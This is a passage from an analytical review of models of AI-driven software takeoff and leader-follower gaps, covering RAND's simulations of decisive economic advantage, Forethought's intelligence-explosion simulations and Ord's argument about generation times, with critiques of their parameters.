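A resting gap takes years to reach. Suppose a leader that is 4 times ahead jumps to g = 5.6. If g stayed there, the leader would be only about 34 times ahead after one year, well short of the resting gap of 650. With r = 1.2, however, the law of motion raises g from 5.6 to 12.7 within that year, and the lead reaches about 180 times. Over the same year, the time since the leader passed the follower's current level falls from 12 months to about 6.

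The equation takes growth to infinity in a little under two years. Nobody expects this, because software efficiency has limits that will stop growth at some point and give the follower time to catch up. Forethought's 2026 paper gives a reason to doubt the equation even before growth reaches those limits. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real feedback happens in rounds. Researchers build a system, the system takes over the research, and the next round begins. The paper calls the length of one round the generation time and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If training a new model always takes at least a few weeks, growth can still accelerate indefinitely, but in steps.

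In the two-project model, a lead can still start to widen if acceleration comes in steps, because the only condition is that g passes a finite threshold, such as ten doublings a year. Steps do make a small lead more uneven, since a follower one generation behind has to do its research with the older system until its own next model is ready.

The equation also has a single feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds loops between research sectors and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces explosive growth within six years. In a race between two projects, an economic loop would make c change over time, and c would fall if the leader earned more and bought more chips. The illustration ignores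 this loop. It also ignores experiments, which use compute that extra automated researchers may not be able to replace, and assumes that both projects automate at the same time. If the leader automates some months earlier, the follower is still limited to human researchers during those months, which has the same effect as a much lower c.

The assumption of a fixed leakage share probably matters most. In the fast case, at a gap of 650 times, the follower gets 80% of its progress from leaks. That means absorbing about six and a half doublings a year, more than three times as fast as the whole field now improves. If the follower could absorb no more than four, the gap would keep growing for as long as the leader kept up its speed, because having a fifth of the compute already slows the follower by five doublings a year. Kokotajlo and Davidson agreed on this danger, that a follower could be too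 far behind to copy the leader.

Leakage might instead grow stronger as the gap widens, since a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if the RAND model included this effect, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size in some runs where it now grows without limit.

Parker Whitfill, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has described a form of leakage that a yearly share represents poorly. If a leader uses each model to build the next, a fast follower could take the latest one and use it to train a successor without paying for the steps in between. In the growth model, this would immediately cut x to the distance between the leader's best internal system and whatever the follower can get. People who replied to Whitfill expected leaders to keep their best models for internal use and release weaker or narrower ones, or to limit how much computation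 outsiders can buy. One respondent added that someone will probably steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

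## RAND's simulations of a leader and a follower

The two-project model tracks only software, so it leaves out the income from a lead and how the leader spends it. Forethought had already suggested that the country leading in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage just by outgrowing everyone else, without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. Sytsma examined the economic side of the question in a study that RAND published in February 2026, simulating two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, over 20 years.

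The study's central term, decisive economic advantage, means a lead that economic feedbacks widen until the follower cannot catch up. Sytsma leaves open whether a bloc with this advantage could turn it into political or military dominance.

### The gap equations

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower. The technology gap (x) is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each worker, human or AI. The deployment gap (z) is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI, and the hardware gap (h) is how much more capacity it has to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 1 means the leader's level is 2.7 times the follower's, and 4.6 means it is 100 times the follower's.

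dx/dt = φ + λ_x · x + b · min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ · x + λ_z · z − τ · max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ · y + λ_h · h

(The letter b replaces Sytsma's β, to keep it apart from the difficulty exponent.)

The technology gap changes at a rate equal to the gap feedback term, λ_x, times its current size. It also widens because the leader uses more AI than the follower and so learns more. This extra learning depends on the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap, because learning comes only from AI that is running.

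The deployment gap widens because better AI is worth using in more places (ρ), and it closes at the rate λ_z as the follower's firms adopt AI and the leader's market fills up. If the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, a shortage term (τ) narrows the deployment gap. The hardware gap widens when the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres (μ), and it closes at the rate λ_h as the follower builds its own.

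φ, ξ and ψ describe the head start. For a set period, the leader gains ground in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model, and then these gains fade away. With φ at 0.5, for example, the leader's technology is about 65% better than the follower's after a year. A "12-month head start" is therefore a year of pulling away, which is different from a clock-time lead of 12 months.

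The income gap, y, follows from the others. If capital adjusts fast, investors immediately build the factories and equipment that the leader's higher productivity justifies, and y equals x + z (or x + h when hardware is short). If capital adjusts slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at once, and the rest appears over the years as the leader's capital stock grows.

### Three routes to a widening gap

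After the head start has faded, the coefficients alone determine whether the gaps shrink towards zero or keep growing. Sytsma finds three ways the gaps can keep growing.

In this model, an intelligence explosion means that λ_x is positive, so a technology lead makes itself larger. With the parameter ranges in the simulations, any positive value makes the gaps diverge. At a value of 0.01, the technology gap would take 69 years to double from this term alone, but the run would still count as an intelligence explosion. Sytsma acknowledges that other feedbacks may contribute to the divergence in these runs.

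The deployment flywheel needs no such explosion. More AI in use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and better AI spreads further. If hardware is plentiful, this loop beats catch-up when

b · ρ > λ_x · λ_z

where λ_x and λ_z are both negative, so that their product is positive. Suppose the technology gap would halve in five years if left alone (λ_x = −0.14), and the deployment gap in three and a half (λ_z = −0.20). The right side is then 0.028, and the flywheel turns if b and ρ are both 0.17.

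Hardware reinvestment can take over when chips are scarce. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and earns more again. With fast capital, this loop beats catch-up when

b · μ > λ_x · (λ_h + μ)

If λ_x is −0.14 and λ_h is −0.20, the learning rate (b) must exceed 0.14 when the reinvestment rate (μ) is 0.1, and 0.42 when μ is 0.05. At μ = 0.003, which Sytsma treats as a continuation of current spending, b would have to exceed 9, far above the top of its range, which is 1. This route therefore depends on a large mobilisation for AI infrastructure.

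Slow capital can't rescue the follower in the flywheel case. It delays the income gap, but the technology and deployment gaps keep widening underneath.

Sytsma first ran four hand-picked scenarios, each with fast capital and a six-month head start. In the "scaling wall" scenario the blocs returned to parity, and in the "stable gap" scenario a limited lead persisted for 20 years. The "intelligence explosion" and "development flywheel" scenarios both produced enormous income gaps of similar size. This happened in the flywheel scenario even though its AI was no more productive than a human worker and every gap would have halved in about three and a half years if left alone. But Sytsma set b and ρ at 0.9 in that scenario, close to the maximum. The equations imply that its gaps would double every year with plentiful hardware, but only about every four and a half years once hardware ran short.

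### The random draws

For the main simulations, Sytsma drew every uncertain parameter uniformly from a range.

| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Gap feedback term (λ_x) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of company research; estimates of a software intelligence explosion |
| Closing of the deployment gap (λ_z) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Closing of the hardware gap (λ_h) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
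| Learning from deployment (b) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of better AI on deployment (ρ) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Hardware shortage (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| Reinvestment in hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year |
| Head-start pushes (φ, ξ, ψ) | 0 to 1 each | Chosen to include extreme cases |
| Productivity of an AI worker (η) | 1 to 16 times a human | Round-the-clock work and up to fourfold efficiency |
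| Capital depreciation | 0.07 to 0.12 | Growth accounting |

Sytsma ran 500 simulations for each of eight settings, which combined a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months with fast or slow capital adjustment. Sytsma counted a run as severe if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the two start at parity, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio. At that point, a leader reinvesting at the top rate of 0.1 would spend ten times the follower's GDP on hardware every year.

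The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome, with fast capital before the stroke and slow capital after it.

| Head start | Gaps shrink | Gaps widen, income gap below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 / 23.6 | 33.8 / 37.6 | 45.8 / 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 / 22.2 | 27.0 / 33.0 | 52.8 / 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 / 20.0 | 22.8 / 34.4 | 56.6 / 45.6 |
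| 24 months | 21.6 / 20.2 | 16.4 / 21.4 | 62.0 / 58.4 |

About 20% of runs converge in every setting. A longer head start doesn't change this share, because whether a gap shrinks depends on the coefficients. It does make runs more likely to pass the mark, since a larger initial gap reaches it sooner. Multiplying the head start by eight raises the share of runs that pass the mark by 16 percentage points with fast capital and 20 with slow capital.

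Sytsma counts the runs in the middle column as decisive economic advantages because their gaps are widening. But at year 20 the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, which few people would call decisive. The formal test requires only that a gap grow on its own. This is much weaker than the verbal definition, under which the follower can't restore the balance in time. About 79% of all runs pass the formal test, and 51% reach the 100-fold mark.

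Of the 2,024 runs that reached the mark, 1,942 had a positive gap feedback term. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel drove only 2. Sytsma reports that runs took a median of about 10 years to reach the mark through the intelligence explosion, though some took only three, and about 14.5 years through the other routes.

Flywheel cases are rare because hardware seldom stays plentiful. Sytsma attributes their rarity to the narrow conditions they need, but with these uniform ranges the flywheel inequality holds in about 86% of draws that have a negative λ_x. AI quality pushes deployment up at an average rate of 0.5, while income pushes hardware up at an average rate of about 0.05, so deployment soon runs into a hardware shortage. In the runs without an intelligence explosion, hardware scarcity therefore does much to keep the leader in check, which is easy to miss in a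 study that emphasises hardware as a moat.

### How the range shapes the answer

About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws have a positive gap feedback term. Dividing the results by the number of draws with each sign shows that about 78% of the positive draws reach the 100-fold mark, compared with about 5% of the negative ones. Every positive draw diverges, so the 844 runs that converge are all negative draws, about 56% of that group. The 20% figure therefore depends mostly on how much of the range Sytsma placed below zero.

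The outcome is also very sensitive to the size of the term. Suppose a six-month head start leaves a technology gap of 0.25 and no other feedback operates. After 20 years, the leader is about 6 times ahead with λ_x at 0.10, 150 times ahead at 0.15, and about 850,000 times ahead at 0.20. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, so when the gap grows by a constant percentage, the ratio grows ever faster. In this simple case, the lead after 20 years reaches 100-fold at a λ_x of about 0.146.

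The upper end of 0.50 comes from this formula:

λ_x = θ · s · (m − 1) · 1.4

Here 1.4 is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency today, and m is how many times faster software improves once AI does the research. Sytsma sets m at 4, from the range of 3 to 6 in Eth and Davidson's work for Forethought. The fraction s (one half) is the part of software progress that counts towards technology in the whole economy, and θ (one quarter) is the share of the speed-up that outlasts diffusion. The result is about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50.

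θ has no empirical source. For s, Sytsma cites estimates that better algorithms account for 40% to 60% of improvements in frontier AI. That is the share of AI progress that comes from software, though, and the formula needs the share of software progress that raises productivity in the wider economy.

The next table recomputes the results for other values of θ, with the rest of the formula and the lower end of −0.30 unchanged. Sytsma doesn't break the results down by the size of λ_x, so the last column gives only bounds. These bounds rest on the assumption that a larger λ_x never makes a run less likely to reach the mark. For the second row, about 1,000 of the original draws lie between 0 and 0.2, and about 1,500 lie above 0.2. Even if all 1,500 reached the mark, at least 442 of the 1,000 must have too.

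| Surviving share (θ) | Upper end of λ_x | Draws that are positive | Runs that converge | Runs that reach 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.1 | 25% | 42% | 5–24% |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 40% | 34% | 21–34% |
| 1/4 (the study's value) | 0.5 | 62.5% | 21% | 51% |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 77% | 13% | 61–70% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 88% | 7% | 69–84% |

Lowering θ from a quarter to a tenth reduces the share of runs that reach the mark by at least 16 percentage points. With fast capital, shortening the head start from 24 months to 3 has about the same effect. Nobody has measured θ, and a tenth seems no less reasonable than a quarter.

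The surviving share would also depend on how the leading country organises its AI industry. In the discussion of Forethought's post on outgrowing the world, Davidson pointed out that if two American projects were closely matched, competition could let German companies use the best American AI, including to copy American technology. That case fits a low θ. A single American project that made its own discoveries would have a strong incentive to prevent this. Kokotajlo expected the leader to keep its best systems in-house and sell the second-best, which fits a θ close to 1.

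The formula also doesn't match the equation it feeds. If software progress runs at m times its old speed in one bloc and at the old speed in the other, the gap widens each year by the difference between the two speeds, which is a constant amount, like the head-start push φ. But λ_x in the equation multiplies the existing gap, so the formula and the equation agree only when the gap is exactly 1. At a gap of 0.25, the equation widens it at a quarter of the speed the formula implies, and at a gap of 4, at four times that speed.

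If θ is treated as a flow, a value of one quarter would produce a 100-fold technology lead in about nine years, and a value of one tenth would do so in about 22 years, just outside the simulated period. Both figures assume that only the leader has automated AI research for the whole time. If the follower automated its own research just as well six months after the leader, a θ of one quarter would have opened a gap of about 30% by then, and the speed-up would stop widening it. The simulations keep λ_x constant for 20 years, so a high draw gives the leader an advantage that lasts the whole period, however much the follower's own AI improves.

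The two-project model also suggests that 0.50 is high, because at that value and r = 1.2, a lead between equal projects still shrank after a fourfold speed-up.

The lower end is also open to dispute. Sytsma starts from a standard assumption that company research becomes obsolete at 15% a year, then doubles that rate to allow for faster catch-up, which gives −0.30. At that value, a technology gap halves in 2.3 years. A gap that halves every year would need a term of −0.69, and extending the range down to that value would leave 42% of draws positive. The diffusion rate of Gan's illustrative follower is equivalent to about −1.28 a year, and extending the range that far would leave 28% positive.

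These comparisons aren't quite fair to the study, because Sytsma's technology gap is in the productivity of a whole economy, while Gan's is in the capability of frontier AI. Economies absorb technology more slowly than laboratories copy each other. But the upper end of the range comes from laboratory research speeds, so the range combines slow economy-wide catch-up with fast laboratory progress.

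### What happens when the follower intervenes

Sytsma reran the cases that had reached the 100-fold mark to see whether the follower could have prevented that outcome. In the reruns, the follower adopts a policy when the leader's income first reaches five times its own and keeps that policy until year 20.

One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's investment in hardware. At medium strength, it lowers λ_x by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02, cuts learning from deployment and hardware reinvestment by a fifth each, and increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40%. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses common standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of third markets. At medium strength, it cuts the effect of better AI on deployment by a fifth, cuts learning by a tenth, and lowers λ_z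 by 0.02. The changes are half as large in the weak versions and one and a half times as large in the strong versions.

| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, positive λ_x | 100-fold gap avoided, negative λ_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
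| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs where strong denial did not prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if λ_x was positive and 6.9 years if λ_x was negative. The percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs, so a single run changes them by more than a percentage point.

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion resists intervention once it is under way, but much of this result follows from how small the simulated interventions are. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, while positive draws of λ_x go up to 0.50, so strong denial can make λ_x negative only in runs where it started below 0.06. A policy that spread the leader's methods fast enough to cut θ from a quarter to a tenth would lower the maximum λ_x by about 0.3, five times as much. The simulations didn't include such a policy, so they don't show that every intervention would fail.

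It is also odd that the follower does the denying. Export controls usually come from whoever holds a bottleneck in the supply chain, and a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader can't replace.

Sytsma's other main conclusion is that the timing of the follower's action may matter more than its force. In the intelligence explosion runs, strong denial avoids the mark about 25% of the time if the follower acts early, and the rate falls quickly as the follower waits. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well across the early trigger points, and the table shows that the strength of the denial matters a great deal.

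In the simulations, acting early helps mainly because it leaves less time for the income gap to pass 100-fold before year 20. The equations are linear except for the switch between plentiful and scarce hardware, so within either condition, whether a gap shrinks does not depend on its size. A policy that reverses the widening at a 5-fold gap would also reverse it at a 50-fold one. The model therefore can't show a point of no return, though there might be one in reality, for instance if a leader used its wealth to stop the follower from acting at all. Sytsma says a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, but warns that actors who wait for definitive evidence may find that the window has closed.

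### The robustness checks

Sytsma reports that neither widening the range for capital depreciation to between 0.01 and 0.25 nor the change in capital's income share made a material difference. Lowering the severity threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold added only about one percentage point to the share of runs that pass it, as expected, because most runs that diverge quickly go far past both thresholds. Changing key parameters of the hand-picked scenarios by 20% in either direction left the type of outcome the same in at least 80 of 81 runs for each scenario.

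None of the reported checks redraws λ_x from a different range, even though this parameter separates the 78% from the 5%. The hand-picked scenarios also aren't representative of the random draws. For example, the intelligence explosion scenario sets hardware reinvestment at 0.15, above the maximum of 0.1 in the main simulations.

The simulations assume that AI can replace human workers in every task, but Sytsma also works out the equations for the case where it can't do so perfectly. Extra AI then raises income less while human labour still matters, though this difference shrinks as AI takes over most work. This slows some of the feedbacks but doesn't necessarily remove a decisive economic advantage. The study doesn't simulate this case, so it is unclear how many runs would change.

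### What the equations leave out

There is no trade in goods or services between the two blocs, and no third countries, alliances or institutions respond to the leader. Trade could make the income gap smaller than the technology gap. In the discussion of Forethought's post, Davidson noted that if American companies built advanced factories in Germany, the output would count as German GDP and the German government could tax it. He also thought that firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines, could bargain for a large part of the profits, because they could wait six months and deal with the laggard instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent leader could buy such a firm, hack it or lure away its suppliers.

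The simulations set no limit on how good software can get. If λ_x is 0.50 and the technology gap starts at 0.1, this term alone would make the leader's technology better by a factor with more than 950 digits after 20 years. That number is implausible, but it doesn't show up in the results because they count only whether a run passes 100. The same unlimited growth carries many runs past 100, and some of them might stall before then if software quality had a limit.

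In the simulations, catch-up also doesn't strengthen as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, fewer parameter combinations would diverge and the runaway gaps would level off. Whether they would level off above 100-fold depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose λ_x is 0.20 when the blocs are level and falls by 0.02 for every unit of the gap. If nothing else acts on the gap, it stops growing at 10, or about 22,000-fold. If λ_x falls by 0.05 per unit instead, the gap stops at 4, or 55-fold, and the technology lead never reaches 100-fold. Kokotajlo and Davidson point out that a follower can be too far behind to copy, which would have the opposite effect because catch-up would weaken as the gap grew.

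The follower can't overtake the leader in this model, because the gap between them can shrink towards zero but never change sign. The follower can overtake in Gan's model, which counts the follower's own research separately from what it copies. Sytsma combines the two in λ_x, so a negative value could describe a follower that copies well or one that invents well. The difference matters if the leader starts keeping its ideas secret, because that would stop the follower from copying but not from inventing.

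In the RAND simulations, more hardware doesn't directly speed up research, either. Sytsma set that link to zero because its effect would be hard to separate from the one through deployment and income. A leader with five times the follower's chips therefore gains in research only by deploying more AI and learning from it. In the two-project model, by contrast, the same compute advantage accounted for most of the leader's 650-fold software lead. The RAND simulations vary the hardware gap, but they can't test how much the follower's share of research compute matters or how much of the leader's extra effort is duplicated.

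## Simulations of one project's software takeoff

Sytsma borrowed a fourfold software speed-up from Forethought's work and kept its effect constant for 20 years. How long such a speed-up would last depends on what happens inside a single project. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from August 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated one AI project from the day AI takes over its research until its software can improve no further. The simulation includes no rival, but it is easy to add one that follows the same course some months later, and then the results also describe a lead.

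### How a run proceeds

At the start, the project has AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Nobody pauses the work to study it or make it safer. The stock of chips stays constant, so only software improves.

Software follows the Jones equation from the two-project model, except that research now needs both thinking and experiments, which use chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributes half. Because the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of automated researchers raises research input by only 41%, and duplicated work lowers the gain further. They combine both effects in an exponent p, the parallelisation exponent (λ) multiplied by labour's share of the work. With λ = 0.6 and a labour share of one half, p is 0.3, so doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 23%. In this model,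 r equals p divided by β.

Each run moves forward one software doubling at a time, using this rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

After every doubling, the program lowers r by a fixed amount, which brings r to zero exactly when software reaches its limit.

A "doubling" means any improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled every three months on this measure. That is faster than the six-month doubling of training efficiency, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to chips, so one year of AI progress corresponds to eight software doublings.

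With all four uncertain inputs at their median values, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the next about 3% less time. The pace peaks after nearly five months, when it is a third faster than at the start. Then r drops below 1 and progress slows. By the end of the first year, the project has made about 4.4 years of AI progress.

### The four inputs

The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes on the day automated researchers take over. Davidson and Houlden surveyed AI researchers, whose answers to three versions of the question implied speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden's formula gave 15, combining a 2.8-fold speed-up from thirty times as many researchers with a 5.5-fold speed-up from thirty times faster thinking. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't duplicate work. They chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because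 weaker AI will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

The range for r, 0.4 to 3.6 around 1.2, comes from past research effort and the software gains it produced.

In the simulations, software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace before reaching its limits, with a median of 11. The project bases this range on the assumption that training the first automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100, and on guesses about how far software could surpass human learning, for instance with better data. It describes the distance to the limits as an especially uncertain input.

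The last input is p, the diminishing returns to parallel labour, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. The simulations draw p and r independently, so a high p comes with a high β.

The Monte Carlo simulation draws the distance to the limits uniformly and the other three inputs log-uniformly. It then records the most progress each run makes in any 12-month period and in any 4-month period.

### How much progress in a year

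| AI progress at the recent pace | Within 12 months | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20%, and advise readers to trust no more than one significant figure. Because the simulated project gets all its progress from software, 3 years of AI progress, the time between OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT, requires 6 years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new way of building AI.

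These figures assume constant compute, which makes them conservative, since a real project would probably keep buying chips. The assumption also excludes the economic loop that Davidson and colleagues modelled. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a software loop that is too weak on its own can still contribute to explosive growth. They find that this result holds even with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

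### Which input matters most

Davidson and Houlden changed one input at a time and plotted the resulting paths. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its top speed. Progress accelerates sharply when r is 2.4 and slows from the start when r is 0.6. More distant limits let progress accelerate for longer and level off higher. Davidson and Houlden call these three the key parameters, leaving out p, but don't rank them.

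The rule for successive doublings allows a rough ranking of the inputs. The table shows how much AI progress the project makes in its first year when one input takes its lowest or highest value and the others stay at their medians. With every input at its median, the project makes 4.4 years of AI progress in that year.

| Input | Range | First-year progress at the lowest value | First-year progress at the highest value |
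|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 year | 11 years (the limit) |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Distance to software limits | 6 to 16 years | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The input r matters most, mainly because it determines whether the extreme outcomes can happen. With the other inputs at their medians, the project needs an r of about 1.0 to make 3 years of progress in its first year, and about 2.2 to make 10. In the log-uniform distribution, 58% of draws lie above 1.0 and 22% above 2.2, close to the simulation's 57% and 18% for those two outcomes. The match is partly coincidence, because the initial speed-up also varies. Still, someone who disagrees with the headline numbers most likely disagrees about r or how to spread probability over its range.

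The last row shows that p hardly affects one project's speed when r stays fixed, though it could matter much more in a race between projects with unequal compute.

Davidson and Houlden also tested a variant of the model that includes the years before full automation, when AI gradually speeds up research. They raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to 14 years, because the project then starts with easier improvements still to be found. The chance of 3 years of progress within one year rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of 10 years rose from 17% to 32%. This agrees with the table, in which a larger r raises the top outcome far more than the typical one.

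### From months behind to years of progress behind

If a follower takes the same course as the leader, the gap between them in years of progress is the follower's lag multiplied by the leader's pace over that time. A follower 6 months behind trails by half a year of progress if the leader moves at the recent pace, by 1.5 years if the leader moves at 3 times that pace, and by 5 years at 10 times. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the leader would have about 3, 30 or 100,000 times as much as the follower.

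The simulation results therefore also apply to a race between two identical projects. A rival that starts 4 months later trails by at least 3 years of progress at some point in 41% of runs, and by at least 10 years in 12%. For a 12-month delay, the figures are 57% and 18%. Davidson once estimated a millionfold gap for a 6-month lag. That gap equals 6 years of progress at the recent pace, so the leader would have to average 12 times that pace for half a year.

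A large gap doesn't require r above 1. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI made research run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human-only pace, and the shape of the curve would not change. At that constant speed, a 6-month lag amounts to 5 years of progress at the human-only pace.

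In the run with median inputs, the gap also shrinks over time because the leader slows down first. A follower 6 months behind trails by 2.4 years of progress when it automates its own research, by 2 years another 6 months later, and by half a year after two years.

These conversions all assume that nothing leaks, that the follower has as much compute as the leader, and that the follower also automates its research. Leakage narrows the gap and lets the follower automate sooner. Suppose leakage alone would halve the gap, measured in years of progress, every year. If the leader runs at 3 times the recent pace, the follower then automates after 4 months instead of 6, and trails by 1 year of progress instead of 1.5. At 10 times the recent pace, the follower automates after 3 months and trails by 2.5 years instead of 5. Once both run equally fast, leakage halves the remaining gap within a year.

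Feedback could still widen the gap after both projects have automated. With Davidson and Houlden's medians and leakage that halves the gap yearly, a lead in the two-project model widens only above a threshold of 20 doublings a year. The simulated project starts at 32, so a small lead would widen at first. But r falls with every doubling, which raises the threshold, and the lead would begin to shrink after about two and a half months.

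Measuring the gap in years of progress, meaning the time researchers once needed to cover the same distance, has an advantage over using a ratio of capabilities, which changes with the scale. Ord notes that the same record of improvement in chess programs is linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

But Davidson and Houlden count every improvement as extra copies of an AI researcher, which assumes that enough copies can stand in for greater ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that this type of model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, and calls this implausible. It proposes a model in which AI improves in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency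 is how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

A follower with less efficient software can make up for it with more chips. But if its AI can't do some of the research tasks at all, extra chips don't help with those tasks, so a lead of a few years of progress would be harder to offset than calculations based on copies suggest. Ord calls models of this kind efficiency explosions and treats them as something of a lower bound, since a project could also use its AI to make AI more intelligent.

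### How fast the loop can turn

The median project doubles its software about every 11 days, but developers now take about three months to train a frontier model. Much of the feedback must wait for the next model. Davidson and Houlden included this delay in their estimate of the initial speed-up, and in a further variant they let training speed up along with research. Each time the pace of progress doubles, the project uses one software doubling to halve its training time. The results moved by no more than two percentage points.

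That variant assumes that training time can keep shrinking as fast as the project needs. Ord asks what happens if the generation time, the length of one round of the feedback loop, can't fall below some minimum.

A curve has a vertical asymptote if it passes every finite height before some fixed date. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and only a finite number fit before any date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is finite and the curve can't have an asymptote, even if each improvement is far larger than the last. The same reasoning applies to the simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years. With a minimum generation time, its growth could still be extremely fast, but it couldn't become infinite by any date.

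Without a floor on generation times, an asymptote is possible if they shrink quickly enough. Ord gives a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Digital researchers double the speed of computers, which also doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then 6 months, then 3 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years.

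Suppose the doubling time has a floor of one month and a rival follows the same path 6 months behind. The leader completes its first five doublings in 46.5 months, and every later doubling takes a month. During the first two years, the rival is less than one doubling behind. It is 3 doublings behind at month 48, a factor of 8, and 6 doublings behind from month 54, a factor of 64. The gap then stays at 64 because both projects double every month. Without the floor, the leader would be infinitely far ahead by month 48, when the rival would have completed only 3 doublings.

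The number of generations by which the rival finally trails therefore equals its lag divided by the floor, the shortest possible generation time. With a floor of one week instead of one month, the rival in this example would end up 26 doublings behind, a factor of about 67 million. Ord remarks that AI-driven research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. In the toy model, the gap widens only while generations are getting shorter.

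This result depends on both projects facing the same floor on generation time. If the rival has fewer chips and needs six weeks to train a model where the leader needs a month, it makes 8 or 9 doublings a year to the leader's 12 and keeps falling behind. The result also depends on every generation bringing the same proportional improvement. If the improvement instead grows with the system's ability, so that successive systems score 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, a rival one generation behind trails by factors of 2, 3, 7 and then 43. The gap grows even though generation time stays constant, because the floor doesn't limit how much the leader gains with each generation.

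Ord finds a constant proportional improvement quite plausible. He sketches an explosion in which growth starts out exponential at human speed, speeds up as AI shortens the generations, settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get shorter, and finally levels off. He doubts that very short generations would be enough to keep an explosion going. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better ways to train models take months, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

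Generation time also constrains how the forecast 10 years of progress could fit into one. If each generation takes three months, a project completes only four in a year, so each must bring 2.5 years of progress, nearly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. With one-month generations, each must bring only 10 months of progress. Some improvements need no new training run, which eases the problem, but the fastest forecasts require either much shorter training runs or very large jumps between models.

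Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. He thinks estimates like r are useful but weak evidence, because the returns to research over a limited period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating afterwards. In a race, a reported generation time would be easier to interpret than r. If outsiders also knew a rival's lag, they could work out how many generations behind it was, even before they knew how much progress each generation brought.

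## What happens to a lead when software nears its limits

A software intelligence explosion has to end, because better software can only make better use of the calculations that a fixed stock of chips already performs. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's simulation study, give the example of a basic calculator, which no program could make as capable as a top human expert. In a race, the leader reaches this limit first and stops improving while the follower continues, so the lead shrinks.

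### How far away the ceiling is

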